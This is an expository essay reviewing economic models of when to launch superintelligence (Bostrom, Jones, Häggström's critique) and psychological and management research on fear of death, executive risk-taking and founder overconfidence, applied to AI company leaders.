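Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that waiting a year would cut it to 19%. Launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of a much longer life, while waiting gives an 81% chance to those who survive the year. A 55-year-old has a 99.4% chance of surviving the year, so waiting gives them an overall chance of 80.5% (99.4% of 81%), which is slightly better than launching now. For a 75-year-old, the overall chance from waiting is 78.6%, so launching now is better. The two choices are equal for someone with a yearly death rate of about 1.2%, which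 people in rich countries typically reach in their sixties.

The last column of the table uses Bostrom's timing formula with these death rates instead of the constant 2.5%. The calculation assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year and that people don't discount the future.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of the long life after waiting a year (80% if launched now) | Highest risk at which launching now beats waiting |
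|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 80.8% | about 1% |
| 55 | 0.6% | 80.5% | about 5% |
| 75 | 3% | 78.6% | about 22% |

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are in their early forties, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is 50. If they wanted only to live as long as possible, they should be among the more patient people. Each would gain life expectancy by accepting a risk above 90% if the alternative were never to have the technology. But at a risk of 5%, each should wait if a year's work would reduce that risk by a tenth. Bostrom mentions that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may postpone the launch for decades, which is the opposite of the danger raised in most discussions of AI leaders.

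Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people would die in the first few years. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. With a death rate of 0.75%, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from about 19% to about 6%. The true rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for delays of a few years, which are usually optimal in Bostrom's models.

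A middle-aged leader who hopes for a longer life could still have reasons to hurry, such as impatience for a better life. If a 55-year-old discounts the future at 3% a year and expects life after the launch to be twice as good, the highest risk at which launching now is best rises from about 5% to about 15%. At that age, having to wait for the improvement matters more than the small chance of dying before it comes.

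Another is the fear that a pause would become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. In the example with risks of 20% and 19%, waiting raised the 55-year-old's chance of a long life by only half a percentage point. A 0.6% chance that the pause would never end would cancel that gain. Someone who expects a great deal from superintelligence could therefore oppose a short pause even if they agreed that it would make the technology safer.

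Competition also weakens the case for waiting, because one company's delay may not lower the risk if a rival launches anyway.

No study has tested whether AI leaders think about their own lifespans in this way. Some have invested in longevity research, but that shows only an interest in longer lives. The models describe what a person with certain hopes would sensibly choose. For someone in their forties, those hopes alone justify much less haste than one might infer from the 97% figure.

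### Why extra years justify more risk than extra wealth

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about the value of longer life from a different starting point. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The study appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

If AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. The limit is 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. Even infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because people who already have plenty gain little from more.

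If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits at 10% growth jump to 29.0% and 26.5%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive. In the model, extra years also don't lose their value the way extra wealth does.

A short calculation explains most of the jump. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, so the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more (1/0.015 against 1/0.02). An outcome that is a third better is worth a 25% risk of losing everything, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one.

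The result depends on the coefficient. When it is close to 1, extra wealth keeps much more of its value, and faster growth alone justifies a 35% risk. For anyone with a higher coefficient, a longer life is a far stronger reason to accept risk than more wealth, which fits the position of a founder who is already very rich.

A cure for ageing puts leaders in conflict with the public only if access is unequal. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and the treatment adds 20. The leader is certain to receive it, but other people have a one in ten chance. The leader's break-even risk, p*, is 20/60, or about 33%. The others gain two years on average, so their p* is 2/42, or about 5%. Bostrom's and Jones's main calculations both assume that everyone gets the longer life.

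### What the calculations leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects above all to the decision in Bostrom's paper to count only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work had emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is taking a person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it lets him disown the paper's conclusions while still circulating them. Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that the person-affecting view may be one part of a fuller ethics and is worth examining separately. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a leader in acting on the result as if nothing else mattered.

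A model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk of going without it. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the background risk would lower the chance of surviving until the launch. If m is the yearly background risk and r is the fraction of the remaining launch risk that safety work removes each year, that point comes when the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + r).

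For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, m is the yearly chance that something other than AI will cause extinction. If that is 0.1%, and safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%. A selfish person uses their own yearly chance of dying instead, so they would launch at a risk of about 5% at age 55 and about 22% at 75. In this model, selfish people therefore accept more risk than impartial ones, even when they agree about every fact, because they will probably die long before anything other than AI would end humanity.

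But including future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. This result assumes that the only choice is between using AI and never using it. If waiting is also possible, later generations can have the longer lives at a lower risk, while extinction would prevent them from living at all. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

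Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the models assume. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it points to a weakness in the models. They account for how long and how well people live, but not for whether people want the world to continue or want a say in the decision. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

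Häggström worries especially about the paper's effect on Amodei, who he thinks is intelligent enough to see its flaws but may be too motivated by glory and ambition to heed them. Häggström offers no evidence that Amodei has relied on the argument, and he bases his view of Amodei's character mainly on the tone of an essay.

An older person might want to delay for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more years of ordinary life to lose. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who may not survive a delay, so the two concerns could roughly cancel out.

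In the timing model, concern for a parent and concern for a child don't quite cancel, because death rates climb so steeply with age. Consider a 55-year-old who cares equally about their own life, a 20-year-old child and an 80-year-old mother. The mother's chance of dying within a year is perhaps 5%, which raises the average for the three to nearly 2%. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the highest risk at which launching now is best rises from about 5% for someone who cares only about their own life to about 15% for this person. Concern for the mother raises the acceptable risk more than concern for the child lowers it. This result depends on valuing the child's possible centuries of life in full. A parent who cares mainly that the child grows up and has an ordinary life would be much more cautious.

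In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to let 97% of people die on those terms. The gamble with everyone's lives is worse for anyone who cares about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors.

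Bostrom has replied that the simple model ignores distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology develop. The later models account for this diminishing value but compare only average outcomes. Jones accepts a similar limitation, noting that many people would consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

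Bostrom also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay before launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. The argument holds only if the benefits reach those people, and it doesn't apply to the leaders themselves, who are mostly healthy and very rich.

Bostrom rejects the view that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little, which would count against haste. He argues that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but little evidence of how much they would risk for a chance to live for centuries.

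**Longer lives without superintelligence.** Progress in ordinary medicine reduces the gain from superintelligence, which is the difference between life with it and life without it. If people had an even chance of living for 1,400 years without superintelligence, their life expectancy without it would be 720 years and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

Slower aging would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom describes a breakthrough that slows age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller chance of dying first than they now face in ten. In the scenario where the system already exists and carries a 50% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the discount rate were also 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause would be almost 15 years.

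The paper considers these cases but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Their likelihood matters a great deal to a 40-year-old, who has decades in which medicine might improve. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and time to spread. If similar delays followed the launch of superintelligence, older people would lose much of the benefit that makes an early launch attractive to them. If treatments took ten years to arrive, roughly four in ten of today's 75-year-olds would die before receiving them.

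## Whether fear of death changes how people take risks

A person can want a longer life without fearing death, and the calculations about longer life describe someone who calmly weighs extra years against danger. In a popular account, however, technology leaders gamble because they are terrified of dying. In hundreds of experiments, social psychologists have tested a theory of how the fear of death affects people. The results once looked strong, but several of the largest attempts to repeat them have failed.

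### From Becker to terror management theory

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the American anthropologist Ernest Becker started from the conflict between people's desire to stay alive, which other animals share, and their knowledge that they will die. He thought this knowledge could paralyse them with dread. According to Simply Psychology's *Terror Management Theory*, people escape this dread through what Becker called "immortality projects", systems of meaning that let people believe some part of them will survive death. A religion can serve this purpose, and so might a nation, a family or a company.

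In 1986, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's argument into a testable theory, terror management theory. It proposes that people hold off the fear of death by defending their worldview and their self-esteem. A worldview is a set of shared beliefs about what the world is like and how a person should live. Self-esteem is a gauge of how well someone meets those standards (Wisman and Heflick, 2015, *Hopelessly mortal*).

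Worldviews can offer literal immortality, such as life in heaven or reincarnation. They can also offer symbolic immortality, in which something the person made or belonged to lives on. In-Mind's *Death and deities* gives lasting achievements as an example. A founder who hopes to be remembered for centuries would be seeking symbolic immortality.

If worldviews and self-esteem hold back the fear of death, a reminder of death, which psychologists call mortality salience, should make people defend both more strongly. Boosting people's self-esteem or confirming their worldview before the reminder should weaken this reaction.

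### A typical experiment

Participants usually don't know what the experiment is about. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, told 110 American students that the study concerned personality, reading preferences and language. The students wrote about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused, then about what they expected to happen to them as they died and once they were dead. Most experiments also have a control group, which answers the same questions about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Any difference between the groups should come from the thought of death rather than unpleasant thoughts in general.

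Lifshin's students then filled in questionnaires about their moods and about whether they were morning or evening people, which created a delay. Terror management researchers include this delay because they think people first push thoughts of death out of their minds, and begin to defend their worldview only when those thoughts return.

Finally, the researchers measure the defence. In an experiment Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994, Americans who had imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who had imagined watching television. Researchers can also check whether death is still on people's minds by asking them to complete words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin".

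### Why the same fear could make people reckless or careful

According to terror management theory, self-esteem relieves the fear of death, so reminders of death may not make everyone more careful. Someone who is proud of a dangerous skill might show it off after thinking about death, even though this makes death more likely.

Taubman Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer (1999), in *The impact of mortality salience on reckless driving*, tested whether reminders of death make people drive more riskily, in four studies with 603 participants. They first asked how much driving mattered to each person's self-esteem, and then reminded half of them of death. Some participants reported how riskily they intended to drive, and others drove a simulator that recorded their speed. The reminder led to riskier driving only among people whose self-esteem depended on driving. In the last study, the researchers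 praised the driving of half the participants, which removed the effect, apparently because those people no longer needed to prove that they drove well.

A reminder of death would raise the gain, g, in the formula for the highest risk worth taking, p* = g/(g + l). Suppose a driver values the thrill of a fast drive at 1 and the loss from a fatal crash at 9,999, so that p* is one in 10,000. If thinking about death makes the feeling of being a brilliant driver worth three times as much, p* rises to about three in 10,000, even though the driver's estimate of the danger hasn't changed. This fits a handbook chapter, *The terror management underpinnings of risky behavior*, which holds that most people can perceive risks accurately but don't necessarily weigh them when they decide.

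Whether fear of death makes a leader bolder would therefore depend on what the leader takes pride in. After nearly dying, a leader who wants to be the first to build superintelligence might hurry, while one who wants to be known for being careful might slow down.

Later driving studies had mixed results. In *Reckless driving and gender*, Taubman-Ben-Ari and Findler asked 206 young people how willing they would be to drive recklessly in various situations. A reminder of death increased this willingness only among men who tied their self-esteem to driving. In *Does a threat appeal moderate reckless driving?*, Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer showed some participants a film about road deaths and injuries. The film made people say they would drive less recklessly, but it made them drive faster in a simulator. The paper's two studies had only 109 participants in total, so this is weak evidence,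 but it is a reason not to rely on what people say they would do.

Experiments with money have had mixed results. *Going for broke* (Hart, Schwabach and Solomon, 2010) found that people made riskier choices after thinking about death, in a card game where some decks offer big wins but lose money in the long run. *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* (Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir, 2013) found that Poles and Americans who had thought about death saved more of their money and spent less. Saving may comfort people because it gives them a sense of control over the future. *Do People Become More or Less Materialistic during Disasters?* reports that Kasser and Sheldon found reminders of death made people expect to be wealthier in the future and act more greedily in a game. Other experiments have found that such reminders make people more generous.

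Terror management theory is hard to refute because it can explain gambling, saving, greed and generosity alike. Researchers can test it by predicting who will react in which way, as Taubman Ben-Ari and colleagues did by asking participants about driving before mentioning death. Popular writers who apply the theory to technology leaders usually already know how the leader behaved and choose an explanation to match.

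### When people expect to live on

Dechesne and co-authors (2003) tested whether the promise of an afterlife changes how people respond to reminders of death. Some participants read what looked like scientific evidence for life after death, and others read that death is the end. Reminders of death normally make people defend their worldview more and agree more readily with flattering descriptions of their personality. Wisman and Heflick report that participants who had read the evidence for an afterlife did less of both. They apparently had less need for the comfort of status or culture because they believed they would survive death.

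Expecting technology to end ageing may give people the same comfort as believing in an afterlife. *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects* (Vail, Soenke and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 360 atheists read either about an afterlife or about medicine that could extend life indefinitely. A reminder of death increased the defence of secular beliefs among those who read about the afterlife, but not among those who read about life extension. An earlier study, *No atheists in foxholes* (Heflick and Goldenberg, 2012), had suggested that arguments for an afterlife comfort atheists too, so researchers disagree on whether the promise has to be believable.

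Wisman and Heflick found a similar effect on hope. Thinking about death made people with low self-esteem less hopeful about their own future, unless they had read an essay about medical advances that promised immortality. People with high self-esteem didn't lose hope, and most chief executives probably have high self-esteem.

Lifshin and colleagues looked for the effect in the word puzzles. After thinking about death, the 34 men in their study completed an average of 1.6 words in a death-related way if they had read about life extension, and 2.7 if they had read about an afterlife. But men who had read about teleportation, a topic unrelated to death, averaged 2.1, and the difference between them and the life-extension group could easily be chance. Women showed no clear effect. The result is too weak to support the view that men find life extension especially soothing.

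Reminders of death may also make life extension more attractive. In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017) found that such reminders increased support for life extension among people who weren't very religious, while belief in an afterlife fell. Many technologists are not religious, so this is perhaps the finding closest to the popular story about them. However, the experiment measured only attitudes, and supporting research on ageing is very different from accepting a 10% chance of extinction to speed it up.

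These experiments are consistent with opposite conclusions about leaders who expect AI to cure ageing. The expectation might calm them, so that they have less need to prove anything by taking risks. Or they might be unable to bear giving it up. A proposal to pause AI would then threaten their hope of escaping death as well as their company's plans, and they might dismiss the arguments for it. The second possibility follows from the theory's claim that people defend whatever protects them from fear, but the life-extension experiments didn't test it. They also didn't measure how much danger people would accept in return for a longer life.

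### How well the experiments have held up

Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate average correlation, about 0.35, between being reminded of death and the response each experiment measured. Any such average is too high if researchers publish only the experiments that find an effect.

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, applied several corrections for publication bias to between 643 and 825 studies. The results differed: some corrections showed a real average effect, while a method that examines whether small studies report larger effects put the average at zero or slightly below. Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies had detected something real but many individual findings were probably false. They advised anyone repeating the experiments to assume a correlation of 0.18 and to follow experts'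 instructions strictly.

A typical study had only about 28 people in each group. If the true correlation is 0.18, a study that size has roughly a 27% chance of producing a statistically significant result. With 200 people in each group, the chance would be about 95%. At the 27% rate, researchers would need to run about 3,000 experiments to get 800 significant results. Either many failed experiments were never published, or researchers tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

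*R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on the blog Replication Index, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. It estimates that 11% of all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have produced a significant result, with a plausible range of 5% to 21%. The low end of that range is the rate chance alone would produce if there were no effect, so the published successes could in principle all be false positives. The range is wide, though, and doesn't show that they are. Fifteen studies had results too strong for luck or selective analysis to explain, but errors or fraud could also have produced them.

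The tone of the dispute has also been unusual. In July 2025 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared that the social psychology of death was dead and accused Steven Heine, one of Chen's co-authors, of motivated reasoning. A week later, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Inzlicht admitted that he had perhaps got carried away and praised Heine's reply.

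New experiments with large samples avoid the problem of unpublished failures because the researchers commit to publishing whatever they find. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated the 1994 experiment on pro-American views in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts in the theory had advised on, and others designed their own. Neither approach reproduced the original finding.

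In the final version, published in 2022, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. An effect of that size would mean that a random person who had thought about death had about a 52% chance of being more pro-American than a random person who hadn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Other replication attempts have also failed. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no increase in patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online. Treger and colleagues reported more failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*.

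Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) replied that Klein and colleagues had not followed their own plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each group at every laboratory, and some laboratories had fewer. When they left those laboratories out, the effect appeared. Supporters of the theory also argue that only some people should react to a threat to American culture, perhaps only white, American-born participants who identify strongly with it, and that small changes in procedure can hide the effect. Chen and colleagues note that the estimated effect was somewhat larger in the laboratories that had followed expert advice.

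Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tested this defence by analysing the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, rather than just failing to find it. Some of the stricter combinations provide little evidence either way because they exclude so many participants. Applying the cultural criteria in full at every laboratory, for example, leaves only 272 people.

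An effect that disappears when researchers change a few details of an experiment is a poor explanation for years of decisions by people with many other concerns. The theorists may still be right that the effect exists under special conditions.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the earlier step of whether writing about death brings death to mind at all. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries collected usable data from 3,447 students. Each student wrote about death or dental pain and then did a word puzzle, some of them after a delay. In the standard puzzle, which had six words that could relate to death, students who had written about death found an average of 0.17 more of these words than those who had written about dental pain. The effect replicated but was tiny, at about one extra word for every six students.

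The effect was also strongest without a delay. This contradicts the idea that people suppress thoughts of death and feel the effects later. Hundreds of experiments have included a delay, usually for that reason. A commentary, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, treats this as a serious problem for the theory. Rife and colleagues suggest that future experiments drop the delay. They also say death may be less special than the theorists believe, since writing about almost any subject makes related words come to mind more easily.

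They didn't test whether thoughts of death change anyone's worldview, self-esteem or appetite for risk. The driving studies belong to the older literature, and no large study has tested their result. The failed replications mostly measured patriotism and similar attitudes. The four original driving studies averaged about 150 people each, and the effect appeared in only some of them.

### What executives do after a colleague dies

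Writing a few sentences about one's own death for course credit may be too weak a reminder of death to change behavior much. The death of a colleague is a stronger reminder, and several researchers have studied how chief executives behave after one.

Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang (2017), in *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, examined how often chief executives bought other companies after the death of an independent director, a board member from outside the firm's management. The study covered 296 such deaths at large American companies between 2002 and 2012. Acquisitions are a good test because chief executives rarely delegate them and running a bigger company usually brings more pay and status. Under terror management theory, an executive in a culture that admires wealth and fame should want more of both after a colleague's death.

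The executives made fewer acquisitions, and especially fewer large ones. Shi and colleagues favour another explanation, posttraumatic growth theory, in which an encounter with death leads people to reconsider their priorities and care less about money and rank. In the earlier example, a leader stood to lose 90 or gain 60, including 50 from a fortune and a place in history, and p* was 40%. If a colleague's death halved the value the leader placed on that private reward, the gain would fall to 35 and p* to 28%.

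Losing a director could also slow a company down for practical reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers excluded deaths of board chairs and of directors who were also managers. Rice Business' *You Can't Take It With You* reports two other results that weigh against this explanation. The effect was larger when the death was sudden, and it also appeared when the director who died served with the chief executive on another company's board, even though the executive's own company had lost nobody. Grief or low spirits could still explain the pattern just as well as a change in values.

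Chief executives also seem to become more generous. Chen, Crossland and Huang found in *That Could Have Been Me* that companies did more for society after a director's death, and that the increase was larger when the death was sudden or the director had joined during the chief executive's tenure. There were signs that the generosity went mainly to people the executives saw as their own group. This fits terror management theory fairly well, since one of its main predictions is that people defend their own group. Greater concern for others therefore doesn't necessarily extend to strangers, who would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

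*How CEOs Respond to Mortality Salience During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Chiu and co-authors, found that as daily deaths in the United States rose, the CEOs of S&P 500 companies became more focused on others and less on themselves. Companies led by more self-focused CEOs were less likely to donate to their communities. This is weaker evidence about fear of death, because daily deaths rose and fell along with lockdowns, business worries and public pressure on companies to help.

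Weng and Kim (2023) found in *Letting go or pushing forward* that after a director died suddenly, companies tended to cut long-term investment, which looks like caution or a loss of interest. But the companies' strategies also became less conventional, which looks more like boldness. Weng and Kim had considered that a death might lead an executive to pursue higher goals through more uncertain projects.

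Weng and Kim's study is the least reassuring of the executive studies about AI. Trying to build superintelligence is more like pursuing an unconventional project with a grand purpose than like buying a competitor. A leader who reflects on death and loses interest in money might work harder on AI because they sincerely believe it will cure the disease that killed a friend. Such a leader would be hard to restrain with financial penalties. But Weng and Kim measured unusual business strategies, most of which endanger nobody outside the company.

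### Disasters survived in childhood

Experiencing danger in childhood can also shape a future leader. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) identified the counties where 1,508 American chief executives were born and the natural disasters that struck there when the executives were between five and 15 years old. They then compared the companies these executives ran between 1992 and 2012.

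Moderately deadly disasters were associated with more risk-taking, and extremely deadly ones with less. Executives who had lived through a disaster that killed a moderate share of the local population later ran companies with debt levels 3.4% higher than companies whose executives had lived through no fatal disaster. Their companies also held less cash, bought more businesses and were more likely to go bankrupt. Investors reacted worse to their acquisitions, which suggests that these executives were taking too much risk. Where the death toll had been extreme, debt levels were 3.7% lower, and the other differences were also reversed.

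Bernile and colleagues think that surviving a disaster without seeing its worst effects makes people less sensitive to danger, while seeing the worst makes them cautious. Because children don't choose where disasters strike, their study gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing executives who chose different careers or hobbies. The researchers also allowed for how dangerous each county was from 1900 to 2010, to separate the effect of living through a disaster from the effect of growing up where disasters are common.

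The main weakness is that the researchers inferred each executive's experience from a birthplace, and some families will have moved away. The results held when the researchers looked only at executives whose Social Security numbers, which people typically received as teenagers, were issued in the state where they were born. The pattern disappeared when they assigned each executive a random county instead.

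In the study, the people who had most reason to fear death became careful, and the bold ones had apparently learned that danger was survivable, so it doesn't show that fear of death makes leaders reckless. If adults learn in the same way, AI developers who have released one model after another amid warnings, without a global catastrophe, could also be growing less sensitive to the danger. This is a guess, because childhood disasters may have lasting effects that business experience doesn't. But it is at least as plausible as the explanation based on fear, and if it is right, leaders will become bolder with each uneventful release.

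### Whether terror explains technology leaders

The best support for the popular claim comes from the driving studies. If thinking about death makes people take risks in whatever they are proudest of, someone whose self-esteem depends on building AI might build it faster. But praise removed the effect among drivers, and the heads of successful AI companies receive plenty of praise as well as a lot of criticism, so it is unclear whether their self-esteem needs defending. The claim also requires the driving result to hold up in a large replication and to carry over from minutes in a simulator to years in charge of a company. Executives who faced a real death, by contrast, mostly became less acquisitive and more concerned with others.

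Extinction is also a strange risk for someone terrified of death to take. When a reckless driver dies, friends can still remember the driving. Human extinction would kill the leader and everyone who might have admired the achievement, and it would destroy the company and the culture, so it would end symbolic immortality as well. A leader who copes with mortality by building something that will last has an unusually strong reason to avoid it. The theory could still explain why a leader refuses to believe that the danger is real, but that is a false estimate of p, which has simpler explanations than a hidden fear of death.

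Fear of death is poorly supported as a general explanation for why technology leaders accept catastrophic risk, and most of the evidence on executives goes against it, though it may well drive an individual leader. The explanation also tends to make an ordinary wish for more healthy years look like a symptom, when that wish can be reason enough to accept some danger.

Terror of death and an ordinary wish to live longer would affect behaviour differently. A leader driven by terror should become bolder after a funeral or a frightening diagnosis, even in projects that could never lengthen anyone's life. A leader who simply wants more years should respond to the odds and to how long they have left.

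## How optimistic founders are, and about what

A leader with no unusual fear of death may still accept too much risk because they underestimate it. Economists have studied this error mostly in founders, because they can sometimes compare a founder's forecasts with what happened.

### What new owners expected

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About two-thirds had started their firm, and most of the others had bought one. The owners rated their business's odds of success on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.1, and a third chose 10, meaning certain success. They gave "any business like yours" an average of 5.9. Sixty-eight percent rated their own firm's odds higher than those of similar firms, and 5% rated them lower.

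8.1 looks far too high given earlier studies, which had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, but the survey alone can't prove that it was. The survey didn't define success, and the earlier figures would include an owner who sold at a profit after four years. The typical owner had also been in business for 12 months, by which time some of the weakest firms had already closed. In one of the studies with lower rates, 34% of firms had closed or changed hands after two years and 50% after five. On those figures, an owner who had already lasted two years had a 76% chance (50/66) of lasting five. Most owners in the survey hadn't been in business that long, so their true odds were probably between 50% and 76%.

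The owners had also already committed their savings and about 60 hours a week. People tend to talk up a choice after making it, and Cooper and colleagues think this explains much of the optimism. If so, the survey may not reflect what the owners believed when they made the decision. The process of deciding can also create overconfidence, according to *When deciding creates overconfidence*, which looked for the effect in entrepreneurs among others. Some of the optimism may also be insincere. Researchers at the Rotterdam School of Management and a colleague re-examined 28 studies of optimism bias and argue that many people give hopeful answers to avoid social disapproval.

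Education, experience, starting capital and six other advantages together explained only 1% of the variation in the odds of success owners gave themselves. Earlier research had linked the first three to success, so owners with more of them should have been more confident. Whatever the true average odds were, most owners didn't seem to be basing their answers on their own prospects.

### Forecasts and results

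Other researchers have followed founders to compare their forecasts with what happened. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Occupational Choice under Optimistic Beliefs* (Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto, 2018) summarizes several of these studies. One of them, Cassar (2010), found that people trying to start a business overestimated the chance that it would open. Among those whose business did open, 62% overestimated their first-year sales and 46% overestimated how many people they would employ. Unbiased forecasters would overestimate sales about half the time, so 62% shows a clear but moderate tilt toward optimism. The hiring figure is harder to interpret, because an owner who expected to employ nobody and hired nobody made no error.

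Employees are optimistic too. In a British survey from the 1990s, entrepreneurs were 4.6 times as likely to expect their finances to improve and then see them worsen as to make the opposite mistake. For employees the ratio was 2.9. Another study found that people who became self-employed had been optimistic about their future before they switched, so the optimism in Cooper's survey probably didn't come entirely from people justifying a choice they had already made.

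In the largest comparison, *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Landier and Thesmar (2006) matched the forecasts of tens of thousands of new business owners in France with their later tax records. The forecasts came from a compulsory government survey, which avoids the usual problem that only some kinds of people reply. About 45% of forecasts about whether the business would grow were wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

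Even an unbiased forecaster can be wrong, for example by failing to foresee a recession. Landier and Thesmar therefore checked whether the same owners repeated their mistakes. A genuine surprise in the first year shouldn't predict the direction of the error in a new forecast three years later. But owners who had expected too much the first time tended to do so again, though the correlation was only 0.14.

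The French study can't show that the average founder is too optimistic, because owners said only that their firm would "develop", and whether most of them were too hopeful depends on how much growth that word implies. It is much better at showing which founders are more optimistic than others.

### Betting on skill

Camerer and Lovallo tested in the laboratory whether people enter crowded markets because they overrate themselves. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), groups of 12 to 16 students played a game with many rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers announced whether the market could support two, four, six or eight entrants. Each student then guessed how many others would enter and privately chose whether to enter.

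Students who stayed out earned nothing. The researchers ranked the entrants and divided $50 among the highest ranks, up to the market's capacity. When the capacity was four, the top four entrants earned $20, $15, $10 and $5, and the rest each lost $10. With nine entrants, the losses came to $50, so the group broke even. With ten, the group lost $10. After each round the students learned how many had entered, but not where anyone ranked.

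Chance set the ranks in half the rounds, and in the other half they depended on how well each student did on puzzles or a quiz taken after all the rounds. The prizes and the number of players were the same in both kinds of round, so any extra entry in the skill rounds had to come from students' beliefs about their own ability or from a liking for contests of skill.

More students entered the market when skill decided the ranks, and the entrants earned less as a group. The effect was strongest in sessions where the researchers had recruited people by telling them that knowledge of sports or current affairs would help them earn money. These volunteers were confident in their knowledge but didn't allow for everyone else in the room having volunteered for the same reason. In the skill rounds of these sessions, entrants lost money on average. They guessed the number of entrants fairly accurately,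 so they knew the market would be crowded but expected to do better than the other entrants.

The extra entry has other possible explanations. Grieco and Hogarth argue from their own experiment that people like to bet on things they feel competent at, even when they don't overrate their ability. Moore and Cain (2007) found too many entrants when the quiz was easy and too few when it was hard, apparently because people who find a task difficult forget that others do too.

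### Whether founders are special

Founders and hired managers both make decisions under uncertainty, but founders have usually put more of their own money into the outcome. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers did. All three groups then chose between gambles, with real payments for a few people picked at random.

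In one test, participants could take an even chance of €300 or nothing, or accept a certain sum that rose in steps from €25 to €250. The more someone dislikes risk, the smaller the sum they will accept instead of the gamble. Entrepreneurs and managers both switched to the certain sum at about €125 to €150 on average, and employees at about €100 to €125. Entrepreneurs were no more willing to gamble than managers when the worst outcome was winning nothing. The two groups also didn't differ in their willingness to bet on unknown odds.

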